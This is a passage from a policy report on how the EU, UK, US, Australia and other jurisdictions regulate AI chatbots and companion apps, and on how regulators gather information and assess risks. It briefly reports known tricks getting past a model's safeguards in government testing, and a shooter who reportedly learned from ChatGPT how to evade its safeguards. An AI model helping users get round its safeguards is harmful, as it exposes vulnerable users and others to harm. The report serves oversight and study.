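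It remains disputed whether the designation covers answers ChatGPT gives without looking anything up. Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that ChatGPT searches for 46% of queries, which would mean it answers slightly more than half from the model alone. They argue that these answers also fall under the search-engine definition because the model learned from much of the internet and can retrieve facts from its parameters, and because users want an answer either way.

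That argument seems strained. Recital 119 describes a system that searches websites, which a model answering from its parameters does not do. The rule for counting users also weakens the argument, because it refers to people who see information that the search engine has indexed. That does not seem to describe someone who only chats with ChatGPT about a failing marriage.

Article 34 requires OpenAI to assess risks from its service "and its related systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine make the more modest suggestion that the chat function could be one of those systems even if it is not a search engine. They add that the designation decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", which leaves open how far the duties extend. Slaughter and May, a law firm, takes the label to describe how ChatGPT retrieves and combines information, including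 from the web.

If the EU's strictest online safety duties apply only when a chatbot runs a search, they will miss many of the conversations that worry regulators most. A question about train times will probably trigger a search, but a message saying that life is not worth living may well not. The Commission will probably have to take a position on this question when it examines OpenAI's first risk assessment.

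### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act puts duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task and be built into many products. Each developer must document its model, give companies that build on it the information they need, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used to train it.

The AI Act places further duties on developers of the most capable models, which it treats as posing systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm linked to their capabilities. It presumes this risk in any model whose training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must test the model, including by red-teaming (deliberately trying to make it behave harmfully), reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The Digital Services Act uses the same term for risks that come from very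 large services, however simple their technology.

These duties apply to a model before anyone builds a companion app on it, and in every product that uses it. But they give developers little guidance on how an app should treat a 13-year-old. The AI Act addresses this with a few rules on products. People must be able to know they are dealing with an AI. The Act also bans systems that manipulate people, or exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability, in ways that distort their behaviour and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The ban could apply to a companion chatbot designed to stop users leaving, although an authority would have to prove both the distortion and the actual or likely harm.

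### Consumer law and state law in the United States

Under section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act, the FTC can take action against almost any chatbot company for unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh.

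The FTC used the deception rule against DoNotPay, which had advertised its chatbot as a "robot lawyer". According to the FTC's complaint, the company had not tested whether the product performed as well as a human lawyer. In 2025 the FTC finalized an order requiring the company to pay $193,000 and stop making such claims without evidence.

Section 5 covers a standalone companion app as fully as ChatGPT, because it applies whether or not users share or search for anything. Its weakness is that it lists no safeguards. The FTC generally has to investigate one company at a time and show that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. State attorneys general can bring similar cases under their own consumer laws.

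In the US, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally prevents courts from treating an internet service as the publisher of content that someone else provides. It is much less likely to protect a chatbot company when its own product wrote the reply, but the courts have not settled the point.

Several states have written laws specifically for companion chatbots, and each law's definition determines which products must have its safeguards. California's law, in force since January 2026, covers a system that gives human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. Its exclusions include customer service bots and certain video game characters. New York's law, in force since November 2025, covers a system that is designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship and that remembers earlier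 interactions, asks emotional questions without prompting and keeps up a dialogue on personal matters.

The difference matters most for general-purpose chatbots. ChatGPT has a good chance of falling under California's definition because it can plausibly meet someone's social needs, whatever OpenAI designed it for. OpenAI could more easily argue that ChatGPT falls outside New York's definition, since a product for answering questions and writing code is not obviously designed to simulate a relationship.

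The federal government has tried to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and officials to draft a federal law to replace them. The draft was supposed to leave state child safety laws in place, which would help preserve at least the parts of companion chatbot laws that protect minors. An executive order cannot repeal a state law; that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. States were still passing and enforcing AI laws in the second half of 2026.

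### When a chatbot becomes a medical device

In the US, the UK and the EU, software can be a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent illness. Regulators infer this intention largely from what the company says about the product, including on its website, in advertisements and in app stores. A chatbot advertised as a treatment for depression is therefore probably a medical device, while one offered as company for people who feel low probably is not, even if both use the same model. If a company advertises its product as a treatment, a disclaimer in the small print does not cancel that claim.

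If a product counts as a medical device, its maker may need evidence that it is safe and works before selling it, depending on the risk. This is a much heavier burden than online safety law imposes. By November 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration had not authorised any generative AI device for mental health.

The test leaves out much medical use. People ask general-purpose chatbots about symptoms and use them as therapists, but a user's purpose does not by itself make a product a medical device. The test also gives companies a reason to choose vague words such as "wellness". A 2025 Illinois law instead treats the problem as unlicensed practice rather than as an unapproved device. It bars companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it.

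### Whether product law covers software

Traditional product law dealt with physical goods, and countries differ on whether it extends to an app. The EU has given the clearest answer. Its new Product Liability Directive expressly includes software and AI systems, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A person injured by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the company was careless, and medically recognised psychological harm counts as an injury. The directive does not give a regulator power to change the product. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation provides for recalls, but it defines a product as "any item", and it is less clear whether that includes an app sold without hardware.

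The UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 applies to goods and electricity, so it is doubtful that it covers standalone software. Australia's consumer law lists computer software among goods, which supports applying it to an app that people download, but a chatbot running on a company's servers may count as a service instead.

In the US, chatbots and image generators are mostly subject to state law and lawsuits. A mother sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed her product liability claims to proceed where they concerned defects in the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in its conversations. The parties later agreed to settle, so the case produced no final ruling.

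### One companion app under each law

Suppose a company offers a companion app whose character sends text messages, remembers earlier conversations and will flirt with adults. The app does not search the web, and its users cannot share anything with each other. It has two million users in the EU and runs on another company's model. Its advertisements promise friendship and do not mention illness.

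| Law | Does it cover the app? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| UK Online Safety Act, as it stands | No | Web search, sharing between users, or pornographic images |
| UK plan for AI services | Probably, for illegal content | An exemption in the regulations |
| EU Digital Services Act | Light duties at most, for storing what users type | Adding search or public sharing, with the heaviest duties from 45 million users |
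| EU AI Act | Yes, and the model's developer has separate duties | Little, while the app is offered in the EU |
| Australia's codes and standards | Yes, for the listed classes of material | The risk of sexual or other restricted material, which affects how strict the duties are |
| China's Interim Measures | Yes, if offered to the public in mainland China | Keeping it off the mainland market |
| US FTC Act | Yes, if the company misleads or unfairly harms users | The company's claims and conduct |
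| California and New York companion laws | Yes | A redesign that removes the simulated relationship |
| Medical device law | No | Advertising it as a treatment for depression |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Yes, if a defect injures someone | Placing the app on the market before the new rules apply |

Data protection law would also apply if the app handled personal data from the UK or the EU. In 2025 Italy's Garante fined the company behind the companion chatbot Replika €5 million, partly for lacking effective age checks.

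Whether the UK's Online Safety Act covers a chatbot can depend on one feature. In January 2026 Ofcom began investigating Novi Ltd, whose companion site joi.com had between 100,000 and 300,000 monthly UK users in late 2025, according to SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026). Ofcom suspected that the site lacked highly effective age checks and that Novi had not properly assessed whether children could use it. Ofcom's *Investigation into Novi Ltd’s compliance* (2026) relies partly on section 12 of the Act, which applies to user-to-user services, so Ofcom appears to think that joi.com users can encounter each other's content. If Novi had offered the same characters only in private text chats, with no web search, Ofcom would probably have had no case to open.

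## How regulators get information from companies

Regulators can open an account on a chatbot and see how it replies, but they cannot tell from outside how many children use the product, which filters are running or what the company's own tests found. They can get this information from the company in several ways, some of them backed by penalties.

| Method | Must the company answer? | What usually stays secret | What the authority can do with the answer |
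|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting or open letter | No | Whatever the company keeps back | Press for changes, or move to a stronger power |
| Consultation on draft rules | No | Parts marked confidential | Change the draft |
| Voluntary testing before release | No | Details of the model and of many weaknesses | Advise the developer, but not block the release |
| European Commission request | Yes, if the Commission makes it by formal decision | Most of the answer | Open or support a case under the Digital Services Act |
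| Study order from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Yes | Each company's commercial secrets | Publish combined findings and plan later cases |
| eSafety transparency notice | Yes | Sensitive details | Publish findings about named companies and use them in enforcement |
| FTC civil investigative demand | Yes, unless the FTC or a court narrows it | Nearly everything, unless a case follows | Sue the company |

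### Meetings, letters and consultations

Regulators can make a request public by sending it as an open letter. In December 2025, dozens of US state attorneys general used one to ask AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Character.AI, to commit to safeguards against sycophantic and delusional replies. The companies did not have to respond. But attorneys general can sue under their states' consumer laws, so companies have more reason to respond to them than to officials without that power.

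Canada's dealings with OpenAI in 2026 show the uses and limits of meeting with companies. On 10 February an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Investigators learned that the shooter had made threats on ChatGPT, according to Ali in *B.C. reviewing legal options against OpenAI in Tumbler Ridge tragedy*. OpenAI had banned the shooter's account in June 2025. Its staff had discussed telling the police, but the company decided that the conversations did not show a credible and imminent risk of serious harm. Later in February Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, called OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa. Within days the company wrote to him that it had loosened its test for reporting users to the police, so that it could report a user who had not mentioned a target, a method or a time. It said it would have reported the banned account under the new test.

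Talks had therefore changed a company's policy in less than three weeks, much faster than Parliament could have passed a law, though public anger presumably helped. The talks were less useful for getting information. In September the US magazine Mother Jones published details of the shooter's conversations, and Solomon said he had not known the extent of them (The Canadian Press, 2026). According to *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026), the magazine's reporter found that the shooter had learned from ChatGPT how to get around its safeguards. If that is right, the Canadian government had negotiated over when OpenAI should call the police, apparently without knowing that the product's safeguards had also failed.

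In September, British Columbia's attorney general announced a lawsuit against OpenAI in California and said the company had also refused to give the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). The province alleges that "one telephone call" to the national police could have prevented the shooting (Owen (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*). The refusal is defensible because a company that gave private conversations to any official who asked would betray its other users. A lawsuit at least lets a judge decide what OpenAI must hand over.

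It is also unclear whether the new reporting test is a good one. A company that reports more users to the police will catch more real threats, but it will also send officers to the homes of people who were writing a thriller or venting. To judge this tradeoff, the Canadian government would need to know how many users OpenAI reports and how many of those reports turn out to be justified.

Consultations on draft rules mainly give regulators information about what a rule would cost and where it would be hard to apply. In July 2026, for example, the FTC asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about AI systems that provide answers (PYMNTS, *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots*, 2026). Companies choose what to submit, which skews the evidence. A provider will readily explain why a duty is unworkable but is unlikely to volunteer that its own filter missed many illegal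 prompts.

### Testing by government institutes before release

Some developers let government specialists test a model before the public can use it. The best-known testers are the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. In August 2024, CAISI's predecessor signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release.

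A developer gives a government AI institute an early version of its model, and specialists try to defeat the model's safeguards and get it to help with tasks such as a cyberattack or work on a biological weapon. The British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, and the US team found that publicly known tricks got past its built-in safeguards in most cases. In 2025 the US institute, by then renamed CAISI, found flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer for its user. The flaws could have let an attacker take control of that computer and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed them within one business day of hearing about them.

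This is a clear benefit of cooperation, but the institutes could not have stopped either release, and a developer that dislikes their results can, in principle, stop offering access. Their tests have also focused on weapons and hacking, and they usually examine a model rather than the products other companies later build on it. A clean result would therefore give eSafety little information about whether a companion app flirts with 13-year-olds.

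### eSafety's notices to four companion apps

On 16 October 2025, eSafety sent notices to Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi asking how they were meeting Australia's Basic Online Safety Expectations. The Expectations are not binding, but eSafety said a company that failed to answer risked a penalty of up to A$825,000 a day. Gordon and Levitan (2025) explain in *eSafety Commissioner issues notices to 4 AI companies* that the regulator can then publish statements about how far a service meets the Expectations.

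The questions covered 1 July to 30 September 2025, and the answers describe the companies' services worldwide unless stated otherwise. eSafety asked how each company checked ages, how many people worked on safety, which models it used and what data they were trained on. It also asked what tools the company used to check users' prompts and the models' outputs, how often those tools were wrong, and whether the company did red-teaming. The four were among the companion services most popular with Australian children, and eSafety stressed that choosing them did not mean it thought them worse than their competitors.

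| July to September 2025 | Character.AI | Chai | Chub AI | Nomi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust age assurance | No | No | No | No |
| Safety staff | 37 | 6.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Used customers' conversations to adjust its models | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Models with no check on prompts for new child sexual abuse material | 0% | 22% | 44% | 33% |
| Models with no check on outputs for the same material | 0% | 11% | 89% | 50% |
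| Red-teamed all its models | Yes | Yes | No | No |

"New" material here means material not already in a database of known abuse images. Subtracting a percentage from 100 doesn't always give the share of models that were checked, because eSafety excluded some models, such as those that only turn text into speech, and another company hosted one of Chai's models.

All four companies relied on app store ratings, the age a user typed in, or both. Three of them permanently banned or suspended the account when they found a user below their own minimum age, but Chai took no action.

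The staff numbers are not directly comparable. Character.AI's 37 safety staff included 11 contracted moderators and five engineers who spent at least half their time on safety, while Chai's 6.5 included engineers who spent up to 40% of their time on it. Nomi had only seven employees and told eSafety that they spent time on safety but none was dedicated to it. Having no dedicated safety staff is less surprising at such a small company, but its users face the same risks. eSafety considered Character.AI's team limited for a product with so many users.

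None of the companies relied only on models it had built. Chub AI used only models that members of an online community had adapted and shared, and it had adapted 56% of them further. A provider that uses a model from elsewhere may not know what data the model was trained on. Character.AI, Chai and Nomi also used customers' conversations to adjust their models. This can make replies feel more personal, but without filtering it could teach a model to continue sexual or despairing conversations. All three companies reported using classifiers to screen for such material.

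Some safeguards were very basic. Chub AI checked prompts for new child abuse material only against a list of banned words and phrases, which users can often evade by rewording. It didn't check prompts for self-harm at all, and it made no changes as a result of its red-teaming during the period. Nomi suspended users for seven days if they repeatedly tried to generate child abuse material. The eSafety Commissioner considered this response inappropriate for unlawful material.

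### What the companies changed

By the time eSafety published its findings in March 2026, all four services had changed or promised changes, which eSafety welcomed as positive developments. Its timeline makes it hard to credit the notices with all of them. eSafety lists Chub AI's withdrawal from Australia among the changes since October, but its own report dates the block to 1 October 2025, 15 days before it sent the notices. Earlier contact with eSafety may have prompted the withdrawal, and so may the industry codes that eSafety had recently registered. Before leaving, Chub AI had shown some Australian users a message that the law restricted certain content in their country, followed by the advice "Please use a VPN". (A VPN can make a user appear to be in another country, so the same advice would help anyone get around the block.)

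On 29 October 2025, while facing lawsuits and questions from the FTC, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s everywhere. In early 2026 it introduced age assurance for Australian users and removed the chat function for those under 18. Chai stopped offering free chat in Australia as of 8 March 2026, the day before most of the new codes for age-restricted material took effect. A subscription might deter some children, but it doesn't establish anyone's age. Nomi promised further age assurance and gave all its characters a hidden instruction to reject child abuse material and encouragement of self-harm.

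The notices gave the public facts that a survey of users could not have revealed, such as Nomi's lack of dedicated safety staff. They also put the companies' practices on record just as enforceable rules were being introduced. eSafety has said it will use the companies' answers when it enforces those rules.

### How far to trust the answers

eSafety did not run technical tests or independent research to verify what the companies told it. It expected truthful answers. At least one answer is hard to reconcile with the findings. eSafety concluded that Chai did not direct users to help when it detected self-harm in their prompts, but Chai also stated that it passed such prompts to a different model, which provided "resources and de-escalation for self-harm". A few test conversations might have settled the matter. eSafety's own account also contains a discrepancy, giving both 17% and 83% as the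 share of Nomi's models with no check on outputs for self-harm.

The percentages are also hard to interpret. eSafety withheld the total number of models, so "half" might mean one model out of two or ten out of twenty. The percentages also measure shares of models, which may differ from shares of conversations. Nomi did not check outputs for pornography on a third of its models, by one of eSafety's figures, and these included its main proprietary model, which may well have handled most of its chats.

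The biggest gap in the companies' answers was how well their safeguards worked. eSafety asked what percentage of each tool's decisions were wrong. Chub AI had no figures. Nomi used to have them for some tools but no longer recorded them. Chai rated its tools as high, medium or low, and Character.AI replied that its methods did not produce such a figure.

Even complete error rates could have misled a regulator. If one prompt in 1,000 asks for illegal material, a filter that never blocks anything is wrong about only that prompt, so its error rate is just 0.1%. Recall and precision are more useful measures. Recall is the share of illegal prompts that the filter catches, which is zero for this filter. Precision is the share of blocked prompts that are illegal. Character.AI told eSafety that it measured both, but eSafety published no results.

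Regulators can't judge how safe a product is from the number of complaints alone. Over a three-month period, Character.AI confirmed 1,527 user reports about child sexual exploitation and abuse, while Nomi confirmed two. The difference might reflect Character.AI's larger audience or better reporting tools rather than a more dangerous product. Someone who asks a private chatbot for illegal material also has no reason to report the result.

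### The FTC's orders on companion chatbots

The FTC approved an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025, a month before eSafety sent its notices. It ordered Alphabet, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap, xAI and the owner of Character.AI to answer questions (FTC, 2025). Only Character.AI was on both regulators' lists. The FTC used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which allows it to study an industry without a specific law enforcement purpose. It defined AI companions much more broadly than eSafety did, covering any generative AI program that can simulate human-like communication, for instance by offering professional advice or entertainment. This definition included general-purpose chatbots.

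Each company had 45 days to respond, and one of its officials had to swear to the answers. The 23 numbered demands in the FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) go further than eSafety's questions, especially on money and on the decisions behind a product. They include:

- monthly revenue for each product, divided by source and by users' age group;
- the time users spend on the product each day, at the median and at the 75th and 95th percentiles;
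- the 100 most popular characters in each age group;
- how the company decided how much sexual conversation to allow, and how common it was among minors;
- every safeguard the company considered, and why it rejected the ones it did not adopt;
- concerns about harm that employees and contractors had raised.

The percentiles matter because an average can hide heavy use. If half of users spend less than ten minutes a day with a companion but one in twenty spends more than five hours, a regulator worried about dependence needs the second figure. Asking about rejected safeguards is also useful because it distinguishes a company that never thought of a safeguard from one that tested it and dropped it because people chatted less. The demand for employees' concerns fits a worry raised by Melissa Holyoak, then an FTC commissioner. She cited reports that staff might have warned their companies about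 doing too little to protect young users, according to ConsumerAffairs' *FTC probes AI ‘friendship’ chatbots for risks to kids*.

The FTC has published its questions but no findings. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex (2026) in June that data was arriving and that he expected to release a report in 2027. He added that such studies usually take about five years. However, the FTC began a study of partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers in January 2024 and issued a staff report on it a year later (FTC, 2025). eSafety, which asked fewer companies narrower questions, took about five months.

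The public may also learn less about individual companies from the FTC than it did from eSafety. The FTC will report confidential commercial information only in combined or anonymous form, and it must normally give a company ten days' notice before disclosing anything the company has marked confidential.

The industry changes so fast that a delayed report may be out of date when it is published, which Ferguson said he wanted to avoid. In October 2026 Character.AI filed for bankruptcy to seek a buyer, blaming "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). If it doesn't find one, the service will close, possibly before the FTC publishes anything about it. By June, more than 35 states had already introduced or enacted restrictions on companion chatbots, according to MLex.

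The FTC can also demand information when it is considering a lawsuit. On 14 October 2026 it sent civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, to OpenAI and Anthropic. In demands of more than 50 pages each, it asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to Curi (2026) in *Scoop*. The FTC is investigating possible breaches of consumer protection law and also plans to make senior executives testify. The investigation followed incidents in which unreleased models had broken into websites, so it may reveal little about companion chatbots. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas but declined to comment further, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. A drawback of gathering evidence this way is that the public may see none of it unless the FTC sues or settles.

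### The European Commission's requests

Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission can ask a very large service for information through a simple request or a formal decision. In either case, it can fine the company for a false or misleading answer. It can fine the company for not answering only if it made the request by formal decision.

In March 2024 the European Commission sent requests for information about generative AI to eight services, including Bing, Facebook, TikTok and X. It asked how they were dealing with false answers from AI, the viral spread of deepfakes and automated manipulation that could mislead voters. Microsoft's answer about Bing left out internal documents the Commission wanted on the Copilot chatbot and an image generator. In May the Commission issued a decision giving Microsoft ten days to provide them. Microsoft risked a fine of up to 1% of its annual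 turnover, and further daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. The Commission announced the questions but did not publish the answers.

The Commission can also order companies to preserve evidence. In January 2026 it ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of the year, and less than three weeks later it opened a formal investigation. Since designating ChatGPT in August 2026, the Commission has been able to use these powers on OpenAI as well.

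### The risk of depending on the companies

A regulator that learns about a technology mainly from the companies that sell it may come to see the risks as they do. Economists call the extreme form regulatory capture, in which an agency serves the industry it is supposed to oversee. This can happen without bribery. Officials may accept the industry's view of which harms matter and which safeguards are practical, particularly if they hope to work in the industry later. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy. Fifteen named agenda-setting as a way for industry to influence government, and nine named its control of information. These interviews record experts' concerns and don't measure how often capture happens.

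Companies can take advantage of knowing more about their generative AI products than regulators do. Nomi could not provide error rates because it had stopped recording them. Developers can withdraw the access that government testers rely on. In Australia, industry associations draft the codes, so the regulator, eSafety, has to know enough about the products to recognise a weak draft.

A regulator that kept its distance from companies would write worse rules. It might ask for error rates when it needed recall, or demand a safeguard that doesn't work on long conversations. The FTC's orders required each company to speak to its staff within 14 days and invited proposals to narrow the questions. This can spare both sides many useless documents, but it also gives a company a chance to argue against producing awkward ones. Ferguson wanted to study the market first because he did not want to learn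 about it "through enforcement". His argument is reasonable, but it becomes less so the longer the study takes.

Regulators can stay in close contact with companies and still protect themselves by getting some of the facts from other sources. eSafety questioned 1,950 children as well as four companies. The Shanghai court in the AlienChat case took its own sample of conversations. Regulators can also pose as users and hear from employees who think their company is hiding a problem. Even a few hundred test conversations with the four companion apps would have let eSafety check whether the safeguards the companies described worked.

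## How risk assessments are done

Providers usually assess the risks of their own products, and their conclusions often determine which safeguards the law requires. Ofcom's *Risk Assessment Guidance and Risk Profiles* (2026) sets out an unusually detailed method. Ofcom wrote it for search engines and services where users share content, so many companion apps don't yet have to follow it. The steps would still suit almost any generative AI product.

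### Ofcom's four steps

1. Identify the harms. The provider considers 18 kinds of illegal content, into which Ofcom has grouped more than 130 offences. It also answers yes-or-no questions about its service, such as whether children use it and whether users can post images or message each other. Each "yes" is a risk factor that Ofcom's research has linked to particular harms.
2. Assess each harm. The provider judges how likely the harm is and how badly it would affect people, including people who don't use the service. It then rates the risk as high, medium, low or negligible.
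3. Choose measures. The provider checks which safeguards Ofcom's codes recommend for a service with its size, features and ratings. It puts them in place, or records why an alternative would work as well.
4. Report and review. The provider reports the findings to its senior managers and names a person responsible for the assessment. Ofcom recommends a review at least every 12 months, and the law requires a new assessment before any significant change to the service.

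The rating in step 2 measures the risk that remains with existing safeguards in place. A provider can count a filter as reducing risk only to the extent that it can show the filter works.

Ofcom expects every provider to use "core evidence", including users' complaints, data on users' ages, and reviews of past incidents. A provider with more than 7 million UK users, or with several risk factors for a harm, should normally add "enhanced evidence", such as product tests, moderation results, outside experts' views or an audit. This division suits a social network better than a generative AI product. People who ask an image generator for illegal pictures are unlikely to complain when they get them, so testing may be the only way to find the fault. But a small provider that is confident in its core evidence does not have to run any tests.

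A service can be rated high risk even if its rate of harm is low. In one of Ofcom's invented examples, a video platform with about 10 million monthly UK users has reduced hateful content to 0.01% of views. Its provider still chooses a high rating because so many people see the remaining content. A small service can be high risk too. Another of the examples is a support forum for people with suicidal thoughts, which has only 50,000 users but receives many reports of posts encouraging suicide.

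### Rating an image generator

Suppose a company offers Paintbox, an app that makes pictures from typed descriptions. It includes a chatbot that suggests ideas for pictures but will talk about anything. Users can publish their pictures and chats under a pseudonym in a public gallery, but they can't comment or message each other. An effective age check keeps out under-18s, and 400,000 adults in the UK use the app each month. The gallery brings Paintbox under the Online Safety Act.

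The first harm is child sexual abuse images. Ofcom has a specific table for rating this risk on services where people can generate, upload or share images. Paintbox's filters and moderators review every picture the app generates, including private ones, and the company has good evidence that this review works. Nobody has found an illegal picture on the service. Ofcom accepts a low rating on these facts.

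The second harm is encouragement of suicide or serious self-harm. Paintbox has only two of the 13 risk factors that Ofcom links to this harm, pseudonymous accounts and image posting. But over the past year, users have reported 12 published chats in which the chatbot encouraged someone to hurt themselves. Assuming these chats were serious enough to count as illegal content, the company should rate the risk as at least medium. Twelve is a small number for an app of this size, but Ofcom's guidance rules out a low rating when the harm is severe, even if there are few cases.

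The 12 cases also come only from the gallery. Replies in private chats currently fall outside these duties, so the company could leave them out of its assessment. If it did, it would be estimating how dangerous its chatbot is from the few conversations users chose to publish.

The medium rating means more work for the company, because some measures in Ofcom's codes apply only to services at medium or high risk of a particular harm, and others only to services at medium or high risk of two or more harms. If Paintbox adopts every measure that applies to it, the law treats it as complying with the related safety duties.

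### When the users or features change

If Paintbox replaced its age check with a box where users type their age, it could no longer assume that its users are adults, even though the pictures and the chatbot stayed the same. Wiggin's *What can we learn* reports that Ofcom found too many providers relying on self-declared ages in their assessments of risks to children. Ofcom expects a provider to make a cautious estimate of how many children use its service unless it enforces its minimum age with highly effective checks.

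Paintbox then adds direct messages, group messages and profiles that show users' ages. People can now send each other photographs, but the company's filters cover only pictures that the app generates. Paintbox also now has three of the nine risk factors in Ofcom's table for child sexual abuse images: child users, direct messages and group messages.

| Harm | Adults only | Typed-in age | Typed-in age, messages and profiles |
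|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse images | Low | Low, if the filters still work | At least medium |
| Encouragement of suicide or self-harm | Medium | Medium or high | Medium or high |
| Grooming of children by other users | Negligible | Low | High |

Grooming was almost impossible when Paintbox had no children and no private messages. It becomes a high risk because an adult can now use the profiles to find a child and message that child privately. The rating for suicide and self-harm could also rise because children are a vulnerable group, but Ofcom leaves this to the provider's judgement. Paintbox would probably also need a separate assessment of legal content that is harmful to children, such as encouragement of eating disorders. Ofcom's *Children's Risk Assessment Guidance and Children's Risk Profiles* uses the same four steps for that assessment.

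The company must assess these changes before it makes them. Replacing the model inside the product could also require a new assessment. Ofcom's examples of significant changes are mostly about social networks, but they include changes that affect how well safeguards work, and a new model might respond differently to the old filters. In a bulletin that Global Dating Insights republished as *Ofcom Online Safety Bulletin December 2025* (2025), Ofcom said it would monitor whether providers assessed risks properly before introducing AI functions.

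In October 2026, Ofcom opened an investigation into whether Meta had adequately assessed the risks of Instagram Instants, a feature for disappearing content, before launching it in May (Fox, 2026, *Ofcom opens first investigation into Meta under Online Safety Act*). A social network that adds a chatbot has the same duty to assess risks before launch, although Instants itself is not a generative AI feature.

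### Yearly assessments in the EU

Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to assess systemic risks at least once a year and before introducing a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks they find with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures, such as changing the product's design or testing its algorithms.

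Companies have to consider how severe and probable each risk is, but the Act does not require them to use a scale like Ofcom's. It also covers harms that may not involve illegal content, including damage to elections and to people's well-being. These harms are harder to rate, because a provider would struggle to measure a chatbot's damage to public debate in the way it can count illegal images in a gallery.

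OpenAI must start meeting these duties for ChatGPT in January 2027. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect its assessment to cover how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects news publishers, because the Act treats harm to media pluralism as a systemic risk. OpenAI announced this summer that companies could advertise in ChatGPT across Europe, so it will also have to consider its advertising system.

The duty to assess a feature before launch is central to the Commission's investigation of X over Grok. People had used Grok extensively to make nude images of women and children, according to Bellissens of the European Audiovisual Observatory, and the Commission is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks. MediaLaws' *The Commission Moves on Grok* explains that a platform must do a special assessment before it adds a function that significantly changes its risks. The Commission seems to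 suspect that Grok was such a function.

Article 34 seems to cover Grok, although X could argue that Grok is a separate product and not part of the social network. The article covers a service's "related systems, including algorithmic systems", and CREATe points out that generative AI bots are obviously algorithmic systems.

### Deciding in advance what risk is acceptable

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which the Commission published in July 2025, includes a step that Ofcom's method lacks. Its safety and security chapter is for developers of the most capable models. Before it knows how its model will perform, a developer that follows the chapter must decide what level of risk it would accept.

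The developer first writes a framework. For each systemic risk, the framework normally defines tiers based on measurable capabilities, such as how much a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. It states which tiers would be unacceptable and includes a safety margin in case tests underestimate the model. The developer then tests the model, adds safeguards and compares the remaining risk with the limit. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must not release the model. By contrast, a high risk rating under Ofcom's method brings extra duties but does not by itself stop a provider from offering its product.

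Setting the limit early makes it harder for a company to relax its standards after spending heavily on a model that fails to meet them. But the developer sets the limit itself and can later revise the framework. The code also focuses on four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over AI; and large-scale manipulation. A developer could assess all four thoroughly and still learn little about whether a companion app built on its model makes lonely teenagers more dependent.

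### Snap's My AI

Under the UK GDPR, an organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment before it uses personal data in a way likely to put people at high risk. Using new technology or children's data makes a high risk more likely, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *ICO launches first action against GenAI use*. The assessment must describe what the organisation will do with the data, explain why this is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people, and set out measures to deal with them. If a high risk would remain despite these measures, Article 36 requires the organisation to consult the regulator before it starts.

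A case from 2023 and 2024 shows how a regulator can enforce this duty. Snap, which runs the messaging app Snapchat, launched a chatbot called My AI for paying subscribers on 27 February 2023 and for all users on 19 April. My AI used OpenAI's technology and could answer trivia questions, recommend nearby restaurants and join group chats. Snapchat had 21 million monthly users in the UK that May, though not all of them would have used the chatbot.

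The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) began investigating in June because it was concerned that Snap had not properly assessed My AI's risks, according to the ICO's *Other decisions* (2024). Snap had produced four versions of its assessment, but the discussion of risk was a cursory table, according to Anthony Collins' *Investigation into chatbot a warning shot for industry*. Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025) notes that the ICO was particularly concerned about advertising aimed at users aged 13 to 17.

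On 6 October 2023 the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) issued Snap a preliminary enforcement notice, which could have led to an order to stop processing personal data for its chatbot, My AI. Snap completed a fifth version of its risk assessment by 22 November. This version considered how generative AI differed from Snap's earlier technology and covered the risks to teenagers in more detail. It also explained how, and by how much, each safeguard would reduce a risk, according to Bird & Bird's *Snap My AI*. In May 2024 the ICO decided that the new version met the law's requirements and took no enforcement action.

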